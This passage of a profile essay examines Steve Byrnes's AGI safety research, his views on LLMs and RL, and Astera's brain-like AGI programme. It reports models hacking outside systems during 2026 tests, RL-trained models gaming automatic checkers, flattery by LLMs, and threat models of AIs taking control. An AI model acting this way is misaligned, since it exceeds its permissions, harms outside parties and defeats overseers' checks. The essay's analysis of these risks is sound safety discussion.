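AI's mathematical results in 2026 count against his confidence. Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that in October OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solves half of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. Amodei's prediction is still open, since 2027 has not begun, but Byrnes was too quick to dismiss it.

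He had offered a way to interpret such results in July. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, argues that LLMs owe most of their ability to the imitation of human text. Companies also train them by RL on problems with answers that a computer can check. He estimates that even if this took half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that the system absorbs. Another way to compare the two is to count "bits of selection", or

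bits = log₂(chance of success after training / chance before).

If random text has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of accomplishing a task, imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%, then imitation contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10. The example is invented, and Byrnes stresses that the last 10 bits make a huge practical difference.

Gains in reliability can matter even more on long problems. If a proof takes 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will succeed in about 36% of attempts. Byrnes thinks this could make RL appear to have discovered a new method when it has only made the model more reliable at an old one.

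He contrasts LLMs with AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which used RL to overtake centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. LLMs, he says, absorb the mathematics people have built and adjust it slightly at the end. As evidence, he cites an AI result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians could quickly understand the result using concepts they already had.

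The Yang–Mills proof partly fits this interpretation. Five outside experts accepted it, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on. Byrnes also thinks LLMs are best suited to fields with a large human literature and answers that a computer can check, and mathematics has both. But he gave this explanation after AI had begun to produce such results, which his view had not led him to predict.

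Evidence from ordinary office work fits his forecast better. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met its staff standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which resembles the weakness Byrnes describes. However, the better of the two leading models averaged about 82% against Epoch's standard, and two models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test shows a gap at the end of 2026, but not whether it is permanent.

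Byrnes has withdrawn the word "plateau". He told Shapira that it was never the right term, because it implies that LLMs will stop improving at everything. He now says that they will never match a brain in some abilities. In July 2026 he was confident that they would never invent technology centuries beyond ours and colonise the galaxy. He was less sure whether they could wipe out humanity without being able to survive afterwards themselves, though he leaned towards no. Byrnes also says he finds it hard to turn the supposed limit into concrete predictions, which makes it a poor guide to what LLMs will do next year.

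Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes's at Astera, thinks LLMs extended with other components are a more likely route to AGI. Shapira put a similar idea to Byrnes: an outer process could watch an LLM at work, take notes and retrain it every few days. Byrnes doubts that present methods can keep adding new and correct knowledge to the weights indefinitely. If somebody managed it, he said, the LLM would become less friendly and more ruthless. This reply makes his safety warning harder to dismiss, but it also weakens his forecast, because if an extended LLM reached AGI, he could say it had become the kind of system he was worried about all along.

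### If LLMs get there first

Byrnes's warning about reward functions would still apply. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argued that today's LLMs are easy to make helpful and honest because they imitate people, but that future AI based on RL would not be easy to make so. He has since attributed the jealous messages of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which urged a journalist to leave his wife in 2023, to the imitation of human text, and flattery by LLMs to training for human approval. He thinks RL with automatic checkers produces models that take their task literally and will do anything to pass the check.

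His main example of the genie is a series of incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked outside systems during tests. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal anything. They behaved more like the genie than like the schemer in Byrnes's threat model. Byrnes considers it a bad sign that RL already has such effects when its contribution is comparatively small, because companies are likely to use more of it.

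His work on human instincts depends more on his forecast. An LLM learns to sound compassionate from human text, and nobody needs to understand the hypothalamus to train it. The neuroscience would be useful mainly if somebody built the kind of RL agent he expects. LLMs could hasten that if they became good enough at science to work out the cortex's algorithm before anyone had solved the reward problem. The diplomatic answer therefore still holds even if LLMs reach AGI, provided that brain-like AGI has a fair chance of following. That justifies a small group of researchers in a neglected area, but it does not support his claim, repeated in July 2026, that brain-like AGI is the more likely danger.

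## What does he do at Astera, and how does it fit the institute's own AI research?

Since August 2022, Byrnes's funding has come from Jed McCaleb, who wants to build brain-like AGI. McCaleb founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar and has a fortune of about $3.9 billion, according to QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article. In 2020 he and his spouse Seemay Chou, a biologist, set up the Astera Institute, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Sharpening Astera’s focus* (2026), McCaleb and Chou write that they want to support important work that governments and investors pass over because it is risky, slow or unpopular. McCaleb told Forbes that he had wanted to work on AI all along and that crypto had been "a big detour".

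McCaleb offered Byrnes a place at Astera a few months after Byrnes finished his Intro series. Later that year, Byrnes told Brain Inspired that he was the institute's only full-time safety person and that he was speaking for himself, not Astera. The job spares him the hands-on work and management he hates, and he told Shapira that he finds it easy to do some parts of the job that other independent researchers struggle with. He appears to set his own agenda, and in each of his annual reviews he asks readers to tell him if he should spend his time differently.

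### From the hypothalamus to alignment

Byrnes estimated that in the second half of 2022 he spent 45% of his working time on his main project, 45% on other research and 10% on outreach, which he finds stressful. The main project was to work out which brain circuits produce human social instincts. He planned to think up theories precise enough to write as rough code, read what neuroscientists know about the hypothalamus and brainstem, and look for a match. In 2022 he mostly did the reading. If several theories survived, somebody would have to run experiments to choose between them. He already suspected this would be impossible, because human instincts may differ from those of rats in ways that matter and nobody can do that kind of experiment on people, but he thought several plausible theories would still be better than none.

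The other research covered a wide range of questions, including whether an AGI that grew up in virtual reality would think the real world was the fake one when its makers let it out.

He had believed for years that social instincts depend on what he calls transient empathetic simulations, brief moments in which one person's brain models what another person is feeling. He had no worked example until late 2023, when, according to *My AGI safety research*, he guessed that people have an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He then had to figure out how social status works, and spent most of 2024 following leads that were mostly unsuccessful. One lead became a series of eight posts about how people picture their own minds, with instalments on hallucinations and free will. Late that year he published *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*, which proposes how this drive, compassion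 and spite might work in the brain.

Any such proposal has to explain how the Steering Subsystem can pick out the right pattern among the cortex's unlabelled ones. In 2022, Byrnes explained two ideas that suggest a way. The first is that the brainstem has crude innate detectors, such as a face detector that responds mostly to three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle. The second is that the Learning Subsystem can learn to predict the body's reactions, so someone who has had goosebumps in a certain situation may later get them from thinking about it. Together, these could let the Steering Subsystem detect that a thought concerns a person and involves something like pain.

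The Steering Subsystem could then respond to a friend's pain with a negative reward, which is the beginning of compassion, and to an enemy's pain with a positive one, which is spite. Byrnes was surprised to conclude that the two share a mechanism, which he now calls the "compassion / spite circuit". In 2025 he divided its output into four kinds of reward, including the Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward that he hopes to adapt for AGI.

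The sketch is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says many of its details are hazy. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups, and nobody has measured what most of them do. He hopes connectomics, the mapping of a brain's wiring, will start to supply such measurements in bulk within a few years.

In 2025 he stopped working on the neuroscience and tried to apply it to alignment. He compared his research in 2024 to zipping down a street and in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. A neuroscientist can usually look up relevant experiments, and most of the surrounding facts are already known. Byrnes had neither advantage, since brain-like AGI does not exist. He was proudest of his progress on how an RL agent could have a reward function without becoming a ruthless maximiser. He also tried to write about a world with many competing AGIs, but ended up with a pile of notes and gave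 up for the time being.

Astera has given Byrnes at least one colleague who can check his work, Seth Herd, who found a critical mistake in a draft about the social drives. Byrnes then rethought and rewrote all of it. The institute also shares his preference for publishing outside journals, and has a rule against spending any of its time or money on journal publications. Byrnes had planned to turn some of his posts into a paper for a neuroscience journal in spring 2025, but his review of that year doesn't mention one.

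Byrnes's plan for 2026 was to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, make progress on it, or prove that it has no solution. A solution would include rough code for the reward function, a description of the training environment, and a way to test parts of the plan in advance. Between late January and the end of August, he published 19 posts on LessWrong. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, published in July, is the closest to the plan and by far the longest. It includes a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, which he leaves unresolved. At least five of the other posts are about LLMs, which he has chosen not to specialise in, and one is about sunlight and cancer.

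### Obelisk and the $1 billion

Astera's own AGI lab was first called Obelisk. In a 2024 job advertisement, Astera described its mission as producing AGI "in a safe, socially beneficial way". The lab was studying how an agent keeps adapting as its environment changes, how it works out which of its many actions earned a rare reward, and how higher-level planning arises. Its researchers built test worlds in an open-source game engine and looked for tasks that people still do much better than AI.

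In Byrnes's terms, these questions are all about the Learning Subsystem, and none is about what the agent should be rewarded for. The advertisement came closest to that topic, with its call for experts on objectives that come from within the agent, such as curiosity.

By December 2025 Obelisk had about 20 people and planned to grow to more than 100, according to another Astera job advertisement, *Chief Operations Officer (COO)*. McCaleb led it, with Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for her work on how primates recognise faces, as chief scientist. In February 2026 he and Chou reorganised Astera into divisions that run semi-independently, like start-ups. Two days later, McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George would run the AGI division, and committed over $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade.

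George had co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins, whose podcast interview set the direction of Byrnes's hobby in 2019. He later co-founded Vicarious, whose software could read the distorted text websites use to keep out bots, and came to Astera from Google DeepMind. He told Forbes he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year. McCaleb has pledged another $600 million for neuroscience. Tsao's division plans to record the brains of mice, and later of monkeys and people, during simple tasks. George's division is supposed to turn the findings into new kinds of AI.

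The list of research questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* has also grown, and now includes what the structure and dynamics of the neocortex can reveal about learning from little data and planning flexibly. Byrnes's threat model begins with someone answering that question.

Byrnes seems to work outside this programme. His title is research fellow, and a short profile, Astera's *Steve Byrnes*, describes him as a Boston-area physicist who works on AGI safety and does not connect him with Obelisk. Obelisk's 2024 advertisement required the new researcher to be in the Berkeley office at least two days a week. By early 2026 Astera was using the name Obelisk more broadly, to cover neuroscience, AGI and safety. But Astera's *Research Scientist*, an advertisement from that time, put the safety part under a different team, Simplex, which studies how neural networks organise information internally. Astera's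 *AI Safety* also presents Simplex as the institute's largest safety effort and does not mention Byrnes. He may have a formal tie to the lab, but there is no public sign of one.

### Is a brain-like path safer?

Astera thinks its research could help with safety because some paths to AGI are probably safer than others. It argued in its *AGI Program* that it would be very valuable to discover that a particular brain-like AI was much safer, or much more dangerous, than the alternatives, because the field could then change direction. McCaleb is more optimistic, and told Forbes that people have a better chance of understanding an AI that works more like the human brain than one that is an alien piece of mathematics.

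Byrnes's position in 2022 was close to the institute's. He told Brain Inspired that he had no opinion on whether brain-like AGI was better or worse than other kinds, all things considered, and that he was doing his research to find out. He has since written that RL and search are a terrifying way to build AGI. That is hard to reconcile with having no opinion on brain-like AGI, because he expects it to work by RL.

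He has never shared McCaleb's hope about understanding. In the same interview, he said he would love to know everything an AGI was thinking but was pessimistic that anyone would. He expected only glimpses, which he calls ersatz interpretability. For example, an RL system usually contains a value function, which predicts how much reward a thought or plan will lead to. The makers could read the value function to tell that the AGI was very pleased with its current plan, but not why.

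A human-like design does not guarantee human kindness either. Byrnes points out that high-functioning sociopaths have human brains and can plan and get things done without compassion. He thinks it would be strictly easier to build an AGI of that sort, because programmers would not have to add compassion. McCaleb's argument therefore holds only if the AI also has human-like drives, but Astera's research questions are about learning and planning.

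### The 2024 reply to George

Byrnes had already raised this disagreement with George in July 2024, when George was still at DeepMind. He wrote a post for George in response to an interview in which George discussed the future of AI. They agree about a great deal. Both think that the cortex runs a roughly uniform learning algorithm and that LLMs are the wrong route to AGI. George compares LLMs to zeppelins and people like himself to the Wright brothers, who were behind at the time but had the better idea. Byrnes often makes similar comparisons.

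They draw opposite conclusions. George wants to work out the cortex's algorithm, while Byrnes wants to prepare for somebody like George succeeding. He asked George to find out how to give such a machine docile or kind motives before finding out how it learns. He could not recall George ever discussing an AGI's motives. He argued that good motives do not appear by themselves. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by planning ahead, will make random moves forever if programmers set its reward to zero. Even curiosity could be dangerous, since a curious AI might take control of its situation to make sure people never left it bored.

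George had suggested that AI will develop gradually, so people will notice problems and adapt. Byrnes replied that hardly anyone will pay attention to a new kind of algorithm while it performs worse than LLMs, as was already the case with George's. Once it overtakes them, companies can quickly move their chips and engineers over to it. He guessed that the time between the first general alarm and real danger might be a couple of years, or no time at all. He also doubted that small disasters would come first as a warning, since people who plan a coup cooperate until they expect to win, rather than starting with a feeble attempt and working up to a serious one.

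George also hoped to keep powerful AI as a tool. Byrnes asked whether AGIs would eventually found and run almost all companies. Most owners might prefer to stay in charge and ask AGIs for advice, but only one person needs to let AGIs start 100,000 businesses at once and reinvest the profits. He wrote a separate post on this question in July 2026.

The most awkward part of the reply for Astera is Byrnes's claim that working out the details of the cortex's algorithm will "basically not help" with alignment. He reasons that an AGI's motives depend on its drives, which in the brain lie mainly outside the cortex. Astera, by contrast, holds that a deeper understanding of how intelligent systems work is essential for steering them. Byrnes overstates his case, because by his own account an AGI's goals also depend on its experience, and the effect of that experience depends on how the AGI learns.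 He thinks enough is already known about this learning to make progress, which may be true, but it is a weaker claim.

### What is safe to publish

The same distinction between drives and learning guides what Byrnes is willing to publish. At the end of 2022 a reader asked whether he would release everything he found out about social instincts, and he said he expected to. He explained that how the brain's learning algorithm works is highly relevant to making AI more powerful, but what the algorithm is rewarded for mostly isn't. He had told Brain Inspired that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would become extraordinarily good at losing if its makers rewarded it for losing. The reward function sets the program's aim but isn't the source of its ability. Curiosity is an exception, because it probably helps a system learn.

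He saw a small chance that nobody could explain the instincts properly without the details of the learning algorithm, in which case he would publish as much as he safely could. The reader also worried that somebody would put half-understood human instincts into an AGI and create something worse than an indifferent machine. Byrnes answered that future programmers will probably give AGIs some distorted version of human motives anyway, and he would rather they had better tools for it. He admitted that reasonable people could disagree.

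By this rule, Astera plans to publish the riskier half. When McCaleb announced George's appointment, he committed the division to open science, arguing that many groups sharing their insights will make better progress on AGI than a few that keep them secret. The institute promises to consider the dangers before it releases code or results, but it has not explained what kind of finding it would hold back. An efficient learning algorithm copied from the cortex would be the obvious test of that promise, because it would be both the lab's greatest success and the event Byrnes is preparing for.

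Byrnes seems to have made no public comment on George's appointment or the lab's programme. He ended the 2024 reply by saying he would be delighted to work with George. The two have had the same funder since February 2026, but neither appears to have announced any joint work. Byrnes's dependence on McCaleb's money might explain his silence, but it has not softened his criticism of the approach. In July, five months after George arrived, he published his post on why RL is a terrifying way to build AGI.
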